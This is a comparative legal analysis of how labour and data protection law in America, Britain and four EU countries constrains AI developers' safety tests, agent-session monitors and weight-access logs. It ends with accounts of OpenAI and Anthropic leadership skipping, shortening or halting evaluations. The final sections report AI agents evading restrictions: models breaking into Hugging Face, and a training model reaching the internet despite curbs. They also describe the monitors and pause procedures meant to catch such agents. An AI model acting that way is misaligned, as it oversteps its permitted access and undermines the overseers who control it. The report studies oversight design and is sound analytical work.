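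Urgency is also a problem, because executives might want a monitor running the same night after an incident like OpenAI's in July 2026. The NLRB recognises exceptions for some economic emergencies but applies them narrowly, and a general appeal to safety may not be enough. A developer that expects incidents would do better to negotiate emergency powers in advance.

#### What the current Labor Board may change

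The waste company in *Endurance* relied on a contract clause that let it "implement changes in equipment". An administrative judge had accepted this under a 2019 rule that required only that the clause cover the decision. The NLRB restored its older rule, under which a union gives up its right to bargain over a subject only if it does so clearly and unmistakably. The case went to a federal appeals court, where the NLRB was still defending the older rule in June 2025 (Law360, *Endurance Environmental Solutions, LLC v. NLRB*).

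The NLRB may abandon that rule. Republicans have held three of its four filled seats since August 2026, and Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026) explains that the Board traditionally needs three votes to overturn a precedent. Crystal Carey, the general counsel who decides which cases it prosecutes, wants to return to the 2019 rule, according to National Law Review's *Lucky 13 for Employers?* (2026). The current rule remains binding unless the NLRB changes it. If it does, a union that signed a broad clause on equipment or work rules might turn out to have already allowed measure B.

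Newly unionised staff would have no contract, so neither rule would help their employer much. A developer might instead argue that it had always updated its monitors without asking and could keep doing so. A 2023 decision, *Wendt*, limits that argument during negotiations for a first contract, and National Law Review's *NLRB General Counsel Issues Memorandum Outlining Top Priorities* (2026) lists the decision among the precedents Carey intends to challenge.

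The federal government has also dropped an attempt to restrict electronic monitoring in workplaces generally. In a 2022 memo, Carey's predecessor Jennifer Abruzzo proposed that the NLRB presume that intrusive monitoring and management by algorithm broke the law if it would tend to stop employees from exercising their rights to organise and protest together. Employers could rebut the presumption, as Venable's *Acting NLRB GC Cowen Rescinds Multiple Abruzzo-Era Memos* (2025) notes. The acting general counsel withdrew the memo in 2025, according to the NLRB's *Rescission of Certain General Counsel Memoranda*. The proposal was never binding law, and its withdrawal did not change *Colgate-Palmolive*. The law has also long barred employers from spying on union organising, so a developer that set measure B to flag conversations about a union would break the law even if it had no union yet.

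### Why a staff safety committee can be unlawful

An American developer without a union could break the law if it set up and supported an employee committee to discuss monitoring with management. The National Labor Relations Act bans employers from dominating or supporting a "labor organization", a term broad enough to include a committee in which employees deal with the employer over grievances, pay or working conditions. Congress wanted to stop companies from creating unions that they controlled.

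In the leading case, *Electromation, Incorporated v. National Labor Relations Board* (1994), the Seventh Circuit upheld the Board's order to disband five "action committees" at a non-union maker of electrical parts in Indiana with about 200 employees. Management had created the committees, made up of staff and managers, after 68 employees complained about changes to pay and attendance rules. They worked on subjects such as absenteeism, smoking and bonuses. The company wrote the committees' goals, limited each employee to one committee and paid members for their time. The Board had found that the committees made employees think they had settled their disagreements jointly with management, when the company controlled both sides of the process.

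Members of the NLRB stressed that employers could still involve staff in improving products and production methods, so a committee of researchers that looked for weaknesses in a biological weapons test would probably be lawful. It would be riskier for the same committee to propose that managers delete agent transcripts after 30 days, or keep them out of performance reviews, and then negotiate over management's answer. Those proposals concern working conditions, even if the group is called a safety committee.

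A committee may not be unlawful if it only occasionally discusses employment issues with management. Venable (1995) describes a case in which a court refused to enforce an NLRB order over a hospital's staff committee because the evidence did not show a pattern or practice of dealing with management on those issues. The law firm still advised employers to write the limits into such a committee's rules and make sure the committee followed them.

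A developer can also hear from employees by holding open meetings where people speak for themselves, or by asking all staff to comment on a draft monitoring policy. Another option is to give a committee power to decide a question. In *Crown Cork & Seal* (2001), the NLRB accepted employee committees with real authority over production and workplace safety because they were exercising management's power, not making proposals to management. A committee that could set the retention period for transcripts might therefore be legally safer than one that could only recommend it.

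The practical danger is limited because the usual remedy is an order to disband the committee, and Carey can decline to prosecute. But a developer that copied a European works council without checking American law would take a real legal risk.

### Who has these rights, and what they may protest about

The Act excludes supervisors, who use independent judgement to direct, discipline or assign other employees. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who make or carry out company policy. A researcher who runs evaluations and writes up the results would probably count as a professional employee, whom the Act protects. The Act probably would not protect the head of that team or an executive on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The people with the most influence over a release decision may therefore have less protection under labour law than other staff if they organise against it. Security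 staff who enforce company rules against other employees might count as guards, whom the Act keeps out of other employees' bargaining units.

Even without a union, covered employees may act together for "mutual aid or protection". Engineers who jointly objected to measure B because it involved reading their private messages would have a strong claim to protection, since their objection would concern their own working conditions.

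The Act is much less certain to protect a protest about danger to the public. In a 2004 case, *Waters of Orchard Park*, the NLRB held that two nurses were not protected when they called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because they had acted out of concern for the patients, not the staff. Engineers who petitioned against releasing a model because it might help terrorists could face the same objection. They would have a better argument if they also complained that skipped tests forced them to sign off on work they thought unsafe. Under a 1953 Supreme Court decision, employees also risk losing protection if they publicly disparage their employer's product without connecting the criticism to a labour dispute.

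Here, too, the government's lawyers have become less sympathetic to employees. In 2025 the acting general counsel withdrew a memo that had favoured vigorous enforcement of the "mutual aid" right, and Mondaq's *Relief May Soon Be On The Way For Employers Before The NLRB* reports that Carey wants to reverse decisions widening protection for group action. Whistleblower statutes may cover some disclosures about public danger, but they protect reporting and do not require a company to negotiate.

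### British law on monitoring and consultation

British employees are harder to dismiss than American ones. An employer needs a fair reason and a fair procedure to dismiss someone who has worked there for at least two years, a period that the Employment Rights Act 2025 reduces to six months in January 2027. Employers can still give lawful and reasonable instructions, and a rule that every model must pass a safety test is plainly one. Dismissing someone for refusing to work under measure B would be easier to challenge, especially if the company had never explained the monitor or considered a less intrusive one.

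Data protection law is the main limit on measures B and C. In October 2023, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, published guidance on monitoring workers. Employers must have a lawful basis for monitoring, tell workers what they collect and why, and collect no more than they need. The regulator warns against relying on consent, because workers who fear for their jobs can't freely refuse. A developer would more likely argue that its legitimate interest in controlling dangerous models outweighs the intrusion.

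An employer must write a data protection impact assessment before starting any monitoring that is likely to create a high risk to workers' rights. The assessment sets out the risks and how the company will reduce them. Measure B would almost certainly need one, because the employer would be using new technology to read employees' messages on a large scale. Under the guidance, employers should also seek the views of workers or their representatives, or record a good reason for not doing so. The employer may still overrule them, but skipping this step would make it harder to show the regulator that it had taken workers' interests seriously.

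The guidance also limits how a company can use the records. If a developer told staff that measure B existed to catch misbehaving agents, it could not simply start using the transcripts to rank engineers. Secret monitoring is acceptable only in exceptional cases, such as a suspected crime. A developer could keep the triggers in measure C confidential, but it would struggle to justify hiding the log's existence from everyone indefinitely.

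#### Consultation that employees have to request

British employees can obtain a broader right to consultation by requesting it under the Information and Consultation of Employees Regulations 2004, which apply to organisations with at least 50 employees. If at least 2% of employees, and no fewer than 15, make a valid request, the employer must generally negotiate an agreement on how it will inform and consult staff. At a company with 2,000 British employees, 40 would be enough. A request may need more support if the company already has such an agreement.

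If the negotiations fail, default rules apply. Employees elect representatives, and the employer must consult them about decisions likely to bring substantial changes in how the company organises work. The employer must consult with a view to reaching agreement, but doesn't have to reach one. Measure B might require consultation if it changed how most of the staff could use coding agents. Measure A would require it only if it reorganised people's work as well as delaying products, and an access log for a small group probably wouldn't require it.

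Enforcement is weak because an employer that ignores the default rules risks a penalty of at most £75,000, a small sum for Google DeepMind, and the tribunal cannot suspend the employer's decision in the meantime. The employer may also withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the business. However, British law lets a company create a staff forum on monitoring without the legal risk that *Electromation* poses in America.

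#### What union recognition adds

An independent union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body, for recognition if the employer has at least 21 workers. Under the old rules, a union that went to a ballot had to win a majority of the votes and the support of at least 40% of the workers in the group it wanted to represent. The Employment Rights Act 2025 removes the 40% requirement, a change the government scheduled for April 2026. The Act also lets ministers lower the share of workers who must already be members when the union applies, from 10% to as little as 2%.

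These changes make recognition easier to win but don't widen what it covers. If the employer and union can't agree on how to bargain, the committee can impose a procedure, but only for pay, hours and holidays. The recognition campaign at Google DeepMind in London could therefore succeed without giving the union a vote on evaluations, or even a right to negotiate over measures B and C. A union could bargain over those subjects only if the employer agreed to include them.

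The union could still speak for workers when the company assessed the privacy risks of a monitor, and its members could vote to strike. British law protects strikes only over certain employment subjects, including working conditions and discipline. A strike over the use of agent transcripts in disciplinary hearings could be protected, but one intended purely to protect the public from a new model probably would not be.

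The employment law plan that the Labour Party put forward before winning the 2024 election would have required employers to consult and negotiate, with a view to agreement, before introducing surveillance technology, even in workplaces without a union. The Employment Rights Act 2025 does not include that duty.

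## Where works councils must be consulted or must agree

Since 1972, German employers whose workplace has a works council have needed the council's consent, or a ruling that replaces it, before switching on a device that can monitor employees. This requirement is stronger than the duty the British government left out of its 2025 Act, which was to seek agreement with staff before introducing surveillance technology. Dutch and Italian law also require agreement or an official decision, while French law requires consultation but gives employees no veto.

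In all four countries, management can decide on the test before release (measure A) largely alone. It normally has to bring the monitor on coding agents (measure B) and the log of access to model weights (measure C) to employees' representatives first.

### What German law covers

German works councils exist only where employees elect them, so an employer may have no council to consult. The *Works Constitution Act* (2001), in the Federal Ministry of Justice's official English text, allows staff to elect a council in any establishment with at least five permanent employees, and three of them can call the meeting that starts the process. The Act does not cover executive staff, such as people who can hire and dismiss on their own authority.

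Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Act gives the council co-determination when an employer brings in or uses "technical devices designed to monitor" how employees behave or perform. German courts apply this to any device that is objectively capable of monitoring, whatever the employer's purpose. In *Beschluss vom 16. Juli 2024* (2024), Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) applied the rule to headsets that a clothing retailer had given staff so that they could talk to each other across a shop. The system could not record speech, and employees took a random headset from a shared pool each day. The court still found that it was a monitoring device, because managers could listen in at any time and recognise people by their voices.

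In Germany, this test is met if the employer can read what an identifiable engineer typed, so an employer gains little by arguing that measure B monitors the agent and not the engineer. That argument might succeed in America, where a court accepted a camera aimed at a faulty alarm wire. Measure C meets the test more clearly, because its log is meant to show whose account opened the weights.

The headset system also sent connection times to an IT team in Dublin. The Bundesarbeitsgericht held that this data alone did not trigger co-determination, because nobody could link a headset to a person. A developer might try to rely on this ruling for measure B by removing names from transcripts, but that would probably fail if the security team could restore the names or a reader could identify the engineer from the project. Even group data can trigger co-determination if it puts pressure on individuals,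 as the court once found for teams of six to eight people on group piece rates.

### From first notice to a works agreement

The employer must inform the council in good time about planned working procedures, including any use of AI, and discuss how they will affect employees. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the German digital industry association Bitkom, explains that the employer must describe how the tool works and hand over existing documents, but need not write new ones. Council members must keep business secrets confidential if the employer expressly marks them as secret. A developer could therefore show the council which copying patterns trigger an alert in measure C without telling the rest of the staff.

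The council can also bring in an expert. Normally it has to show that it needs one, but since 2021 the Act has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. So an AI developer can't refuse an expert on the ground that its own staff, perhaps including the council members, already understand AI. The two sides still have to agree on the person, the scope of the work and the fee. If they can't, the council can ask a labour court for a ruling that takes the place of the employer's agreement.

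Negotiation normally ends in a works agreement, a written contract between employer and council that binds the employer and gives employees rights directly. An employee can waive those rights only with the council's consent. Either side can usually end the agreement with three months' notice, but on matters such as monitoring, its terms continue until a new agreement replaces them. For example, a company that had agreed not to use transcripts in performance reviews would still be bound by that promise after its notice expired.

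If the talks fail, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers of members from each side and a neutral chair. A labour court appoints the chair if the two sides can't agree on one. The members first vote without the chair, who joins a second vote if they tie. The board's award takes the place of an agreement, and the employer pays the costs. So the council's "veto" only lets it make management wait, explain itself and risk terms that management did not choose. A determined employer with a good safety case would probably get some version of measure B eventually.

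The conciliation board's power to approve monitoring is limited. In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2017), an insurer with 38 claims offices wanted regular statistics on each claims handler's completed work, backlog and telephone calls. A conciliation board allowed this with seemingly careful safeguards. Managers could see an individual's figures only if they differed considerably from the group's average, and lost access to the reports after 12 or 26 weeks. But the court declared the board's decision void because the system permanently recorded the main part of people's work throughout their working time, and the employer's interests did not justify such a serious intrusion.

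A monitor that reads every agent session could come close to this at a company where engineers do most of their work through agents. The developer would reply that measure B checks software for dangerous behaviour and does not count anyone's output, and that the reasons for it are much weightier than evening out workloads. That is a good argument, but German courts have not yet tested it on a monitor of this kind.

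### Acting without the council

According to Haufe, a German legal publisher, a measure is valid only if the employer respects co-determination. If the works council has not given its required consent, employees can generally refuse instructions that depend on it, and the council can ask a labour court to order the employer to stop using the system. After a gross breach, the court can threaten a fine of up to €10,000 for each further violation. An AI developer could easily afford that fine, so the order to stop using the system matters more.

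Urgency rarely excuses an employer from getting the council's consent first. The Act lets an employer make an urgent hire or transfer provisionally while the council's consent is in dispute, but section 87 contains no similar rule for monitoring. German courts leave room for employers to act alone only in extreme emergencies, such as a fire or flood. An AI agent copying itself out of the company might qualify, at least for the hours needed to stop it, but a general wish to tighten security after an incident would not.

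Gehrmann and colleagues suggest a more practical option for difficult negotiations, a temporary toleration agreement that lets the employer start using a tool while the council audits it and both sides learn its risks. A developer that expected incidents could agree on such terms in advance, much as an American employer could negotiate emergency powers with its union.

Employers can sometimes use evidence they gathered unlawfully. In 2023 the Federal Labour Court allowed an employer to use footage from a visible camera at a factory gate to show that a worker had left before his shift, even if the company had broken data protection law. It also held that an employer and works council can't agree to bar courts from considering such evidence. But in 2017 the court rejected evidence from a keylogger, software that had recorded everything a web developer typed, because the employer had installed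 it without a concrete suspicion of serious misconduct. Unlawfully monitoring everyone's sessions without such a suspicion would more closely resemble the keylogger case.

### The Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT

In January 2024, in one of the first German cases on generative AI, the Hamburg Labour Court refused a works council's request for an urgent order banning ChatGPT at a medical technology manufacturer. The company had let employees use ChatGPT voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense, and had published guidelines for it on the intranet (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024). According to a summary on LexBlog, the court found that the works council had no right of co-determination under the rules on conduct, monitoring or health protection.

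The decision depended on the manufacturer being unable to read the data OpenAI held about employees' conversations. Bird & Bird, a law firm, notes that employees used the tool only through a browser, and Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) limits the result to employers that provide no AI infrastructure of their own. For a developer that runs its own coding agents and stores the sessions, the same reasoning supports the opposite result. OpenAI would find it particularly hard to rely on the case, because it would be both the employer and the company holding the chats.

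### When a law already requires the monitoring

Co-determination under section 87 applies only "in so far as" legislation or a collective agreement does not already prescribe the matter. If a statute specifies exactly what the employer must do, the council has nothing left to decide. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Beschluss vom 13. September 2022* (2022) concerned a works council at a residential care home that wanted to force its employers to introduce electronic time recording. The court held that the law already obliged the employers to record working time, so the council had a say only in how they recorded it. The law left open whether to use software, paper or something else.

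Loschelder (2025) reports that a labour court in Zwickau made a similar distinction. German law requires larger employers to have an internal office for whistleblowers' reports. The court held that setting up the office was an organisational decision for the employer, but that rules on how employees should use it needed the works council's agreement.

A law can therefore require an AI developer to control a risk and still leave the works council a say in how. Directly applicable EU regulations count as legislation for this purpose, and Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to protect those models against theft. A works council therefore could not insist on leaving the weights unprotected. But the Article does not prescribe a log with employees' names, a retention period or a list of people who may read the log, so those details would remain subject to co-determination.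 The council's position on measure B is stronger, because the AI Act does not clearly require a monitor on employees' agent sessions at all.

A developer might have trouble relying on the AI Act even for measure C. The Bundesarbeitsgericht refers to rules that bind the employer, but Article 55 binds the provider of the model. OpenAI's provider in the EU is an Irish company, and a different company may employ its staff in Munich. A court might disregard the distinction between companies in the same group, but the works council would have a reasonable argument.

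The other documents a safety team might cite are weaker still. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, a safety framework is the company's own policy, and California's SB 53 is foreign law. In 2008 the Federal Labour Court considered an ethics code that the American company Honeywell had issued worldwide, partly to satisfy US stock market rules. The court held that such foreign rules did not remove the German council's rights. But if the European Commission issued a binding order requiring a developer to keep a particular log in a particular way, the council would have little left to negotiate.

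### France, the Netherlands and Italy

The table compares the rules for monitoring measures such as B and C.

| | Germany | France | Netherlands | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks for employees | Works council, if staff elect one | Social and economic committee | Works council | Union representatives in the company |
| What the employer needs | Consent | An opinion, which may be negative | Consent | A union agreement |
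| What happens if they disagree | Conciliation board decides | Management decides | Employer can ask a court for permission | Employer can ask the labour inspectorate for authorisation |
| Main risk of going ahead anyway | Order to stop | Suspension until consultation ends | Council can have the decision annulled | Criminal penalties |

#### France: management can overrule the committee but has to wait

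In French companies with at least 50 employees, management must consult the social and economic committee before introducing important new technology. The Labour Code separately requires consultation before an employer decides to use any technique for monitoring employees' activity. The committee normally has one month to give its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. After that, the law treats silence as a negative opinion, and management may proceed.

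French courts have enforced the waiting period. Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), a law journal, describes a company that wanted to test several AI applications and had repeatedly ignored its committee's requests for consultation. Management opened a consultation only after the committee went to court. On 14 February 2025 the court in Nanterre suspended the tools until the consultation was over. CMS's *Intelligence artificielle* explains that the company had called the project a pilot, but the judge considered that it had already begun to introduce the applications because some had been in use for months. Mondaq points out that this leaves some doubt about whether a very limited test requires consultation, since the court seems to require it only after the first concrete trials.

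That July, according to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*, a court in Créteil suspended generative AI tools at a press group and, for the first time in such a case, expressly relied on the rule about new technology. In what appears to be the same case, the journalists' union SNJ reports that the publisher Infopro Digital had to switch off all its generative AI tools or pay €1,000 a day, and had to pay each committee €5,000 in damages. The publisher had argued that generative AI was not a new technology. Management sometimes suspends tools without a court order, as the technology company CS Group France did with two new programs while it waited for the judge's decision in a case before the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre (2026).

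Not every AI tool requires consultation. In February 2026 a Paris court refused to treat Microsoft's Copilot 365 assistant as an important project. CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* describes the run of earlier decisions from which this ruling departed. The ruling might help a developer that gives its staff a chatbot, but it would help much less with measure B, because the separate rule on monitoring techniques applies however small the project is.

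An AI developer that plans ahead can comply with the French system fairly easily. It could introduce measure B after a month or two of consultation, even if the committee objected. A developer that switched the monitor on before consulting could lose the use of it for longer than the consultation would have taken.

#### The Netherlands: a judge can replace consent

Dutch companies with at least 50 employees must have a works council. Under Article 27 of the Works Councils Act, the employer needs the council's consent for rules on handling employees' personal data and for systems aimed at or suitable for checking attendance, behaviour or performance. The words "suitable for" make the Dutch test close to the German one, so measures B and C would normally need consent.

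If the council refuses, the employer can ask a local judge for permission. The judge may grant it if the refusal is unreasonable, or if compelling organisational, economic or social reasons require the decision. A developer that had just lost control of an AI agent would have a strong case on the second ground. If the employer goes ahead without consent or permission, the council has one month after learning of the decision to declare it void.

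#### Italy: a union agreement or an official authorisation

Article 4 of Italy's 1970 Workers' Statute covers equipment that allows remote monitoring of workers. An employer may use it only for organisational or production needs, safety at work or the protection of company property. The employer also needs an agreement with the union representatives in the company or, failing that, authorisation from the labour inspectorate. A company without union representatives must still apply to the inspectorate, so the rule also protects staff who haven't organised.

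Since 2015 the Article 4 procedure has not applied to tools that employees use to do their work. A coding agent is plainly such a tool, but a second AI model that reads the sessions is harder to classify as one, because the engineer could work without it. Italy's data protection authority interpreted the exemption similarly narrowly for email in 2024, advising that an employer who keeps records of who wrote to whom for more than about 21 days will usually need to follow the procedure. Measure C has a clearer lawful purpose, since model weights are company property, but it would probably need an agreement or authorisation too.

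### Limits on a measure that everyone has agreed to

In December 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that works agreements between employers and works councils must meet the minimum standards of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and that national courts can check whether they do. The case arose because a German company testing the personnel software Workday had sent its American parent more employee data than its works agreement allowed. In 2025 Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded one employee €200 for losing control over the data. The award was small, but the case should concern a developer whose safety team in San Francisco reads transcripts from its Munich office.

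The GDPR requires a lawful reason for collecting personal data. Individual consent is as weak a basis here as in Britain, and Gehrmann and colleagues point out that employees can also withdraw it. A developer that relied instead on its legitimate interest in controlling dangerous models would have to show that it could not achieve the same result with less personal data, for instance by hiding names until a reviewer confirmed that something had gone wrong. The GDPR also generally forbids fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, so a flag from measure B could not lead automatically to a dismissal. Data protection fines can be far larger than those for bypassing a works council. In 2020 Hamburg's regulator fined H&M €35.3 million for keeping detailed records of employees' private lives.

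Human rights law adds its own test. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered a sales engineer whose employer had secretly read his messages on a work account, including some to his brother and his fiancée. The company had banned private use of its computers, and it dismissed him. By eleven votes to six, the court found that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life. They should have asked:

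- whether the employer had told him in advance about the monitoring and its extent
- how much of his communication it read, for how long, and how many people saw it
- what legitimate reason it had, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what the monitoring led to, and what safeguards he had

The court said that an employer's instructions can't reduce private social life at work to zero. A notice that "we may monitor anything" would therefore not be enough for measure B, even if every engineer had signed it. But secret monitoring can sometimes be lawful. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the same court accepted a supermarket's use of hidden cameras for ten days because the supermarket reasonably suspected serious theft. A developer with real evidence that someone was stealing weights could probably justify a short, targeted secret investigation more easily than permanent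 secret logging.

Article 26(7) of the AI Act also requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. High-risk systems include those intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour or performance. The duty was due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027. It would probably cover an AI model that looks for suspicious employees in the access log of measure C. It might not cover measure B if the developer intended the monitor only to assess agents, though that would be hard to argue once managers used the results to assess people. The Act requires employers only to inform workers, and it allows countries to keep laws that protect workers better, so it does not weaken co-determination. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

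### An 80-person office in Munich

These rules already matter to the leading developers. OpenAI announced a Munich office in February 2025, and Anthropic announced offices in Munich and Paris that November. Google has a large engineering centre in Munich, AI researchers in Paris, and offices in Amsterdam and Milan. Meta has had an AI laboratory in Paris since 2015, and the French developer Mistral has its headquarters there. No works council is publicly known at OpenAI's or Anthropic's Munich office. There is also no known published works agreement on safety monitoring at an AI developer, so the following example relies on general German law.

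Suppose an American developer employs 80 people in Munich through a German subsidiary, and they have elected a works council, which would have five members at that size. The head office in California wants to introduce all three measures worldwide on the same day.

Measure A could go ahead that day. The decision to hold back an untested model concerns the product, so the council can neither block it nor demand a stricter test. The Munich managers should still tell the council if the tests will change how people work. They would need its agreement before ordering weekend shifts to finish an evaluation, because working hours are also subject to co-determination. They might also need its agreement to use the testing software if it records which employee approved each result.

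For measure C, the company should first check whether anyone in Munich can open the weights. If nobody can, there may be nothing to negotiate. If a few engineers can, managers should give the council a list of what the log records and who sees it, explain the alert rules in confidence, and propose a short agreement. Given the value of the weights and the EU's security requirements, the council would have little reason to oppose the log itself, and would more likely ask what happens to an engineer after a false alarm.

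Measure B would take the longest. The head office should exclude Munich accounts from the monitor until the works council agrees, even though the system runs from California. In the headset case, running the system from Dublin did not remove co-determination, but it moved the matter from the local works council to the central one, which represented all the company's German shops. If a company has only one German office, the local council would handle it.

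The Munich managers would then explain the monitor, pay for an expert on agreed terms, write a data protection impact assessment and start negotiating. If the head office thought running agents unmonitored in the meantime was too dangerous, it could restrict their use in Munich or offer a toleration agreement. Either choice would put some pressure on both sides, since engineers at an AI developer won't want to work without agents for long. If the talks stalled, the company could go to the conciliation board, a process that might take months.

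A works agreement on measure B might contain terms like these:

- The monitor exists to find agents that exceed their task, evade restrictions or endanger systems. Any new purpose needs a new agreement.
- An AI model may read all sessions, but only named members of the safety team may read a flagged one. They see the employee's name only if they need it to investigate, and the system records each time they reveal one.
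- The company deletes unflagged sessions after 30 days and flagged ones six months after it closes the investigation.
- Managers may not use the records to assess performance, compare employees or measure working time.
- The company may use a session in a disciplinary case only if it shows deliberate and serious misconduct, such as helping an agent to steal weights. A person must review it, and the employee must be able to respond.
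- The council can inspect the access records twice a year, with its expert, and the company must tell it before making a significant change to what the monitor looks for.

Most of these terms have precedents in ordinary workplaces. MitbestimmungsPraxis (2016), a German series on co-determination, lists a closed set of purposes and limits on data collection among the usual contents of works agreements on employee data. But the council might not be able to make the company accept all of the terms. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a 2024 decision by a regional labour court in Hesse that data protection questions, which often include deletion periods and storage locations, do not fall under compulsory co-determination. The company could refuse to negotiate over the 30-day retention period, but the GDPR requires it to set one anyway, and agreeing on one with the council might get the monitor running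 sooner.

Under the Federal Labour Court's 2023 decision, the disciplinary clause could not stop a judge from considering a transcript if a dismissal went to court. The clause would still bind the managers who decide whether to dismiss someone, and any dismissal would be void unless they consulted the council first.

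## Cases in which leadership ordered, skipped or halted evaluations

A developer might wait months for a German works council to agree to a new monitor. The leading American developers make most of their safety decisions at headquarters, where they need no such agreement, and their executives have imposed or suspended safety measures within days. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI, partly because it has had the most public trouble, so they may not be typical.

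### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and the four directors who voted to dismiss him were a majority of its six members, so they needed nobody else's consent. They did not consult the staff. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, its largest investor, unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

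OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not sustain the dismissal when nearly all employees opposed it. Employees had no formal say, so their influence came from threatening to leave, and they used it to protect a chief executive rather than a safety rule.

Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, said in a May 2024 interview that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey gives examples in *The Optimist* (2025). A joint OpenAI-Microsoft board reviewed the safety of new releases. Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for evidence, she found approval for only one. The directors also learned from an employee, not from Altman, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in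 India without the joint board's approval. Microsoft denied this to the New York Times in 2024 and then confirmed it.

OpenAI's account is different. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated for the company, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. The two accounts partly overlap, because directors who can't believe what they are told about safety reviews have lost both trust in the chief executive and control over safety.

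A month after the crisis, OpenAI adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* quotes the rule that the Safety Advisory Group would send reports to leadership and the board at the same time. Directors would therefore no longer depend on the chief executive for test results, although leadership still made the decisions.

### Shorter tests in 2024 and 2025

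OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported complaints from employees that the company had squeezed the safety tests into one week to meet the launch date and had sent invitations to the launch party before anyone knew the results. A member of the team responsible said the week had been enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing was tight. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

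Eight days after that launch, OpenAI (2024) promised to allow more time for safety testing before major releases. But by April 2025, the Financial Times was reporting that the company had cut its testing from months to days, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI replied that its practices were still "really rigorous". Johannes Heidecke, who was responsible for preparedness, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance" (The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). He may be right about tests that software can run and mark, but automation is less obviously a substitute for outside experts who need time to find out what a model can do.

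OpenAI released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing a safety report for it. The company released GPT-4.1 without a report, arguing that it was not a frontier model. Without a report, outsiders cannot check whether the tests were run, though they may have been.

Developers can also drop a test by rewriting the policy that requires it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the company's April 2025 Preparedness Framework no longer included a promise to fine-tune models (give them extra training) on risky subjects such as bioengineering and then test them.

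In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including "warning sign evaluations", before it trained a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with third-level protections but without having published those evaluations. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had changed the system in October 2024, and that its current policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Its own rules allowed the change, which it had disclosed in a marked-up document on its website.

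Journalists and former staff found these changes by comparing published documents. That method can't detect a manager removing a test from an internal plan, so the public cases can't show how often companies quietly drop evaluations. Employees may not know either. One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that they could never really tell what the company had promised or whether anyone had done it, because safety procedures were so "siloed".

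Executives have also ordered extra tests at short notice. In July 2025, days before the planned release, Altman announced on X that OpenAI would postpone its first open-weight (freely downloadable) model in years for a second time. He gave no new date, the Greek site Liberal.gr reported, citing TechCrunch. Altman said the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas because it could not recall the weights after release. OpenAI released the model the following month.

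### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company barred frontier models in its research clusters from any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then assessed jobs individually before letting them resume. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, would reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It suspended internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*.

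OpenAI announced a broader slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold. Altman said that capabilities were advancing faster and that the company had committed to intervene when its safety work fell behind (EdexLive, *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*). Mia Glaese, its head of research, told reporters that OpenAI would meet higher standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development" (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*).

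The Preparedness Framework's rules on Critical models gave management grounds for restricting Astra, but they did not require a two-week pause. Management decided how long the pause would last, which models it would cover and the conditions for resuming.

OpenAI also gave some staff the job of stopping a model. Help Net Security reported that if the monitor flagged a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, the company expected them to pause the activity.

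The next incident showed that this procedure was not yet reliable. On 20 September, a model in a training run that was supposed to be offline reached the internet. The monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, and it was unclear whether it should have. Someone halted it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert (Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026)).

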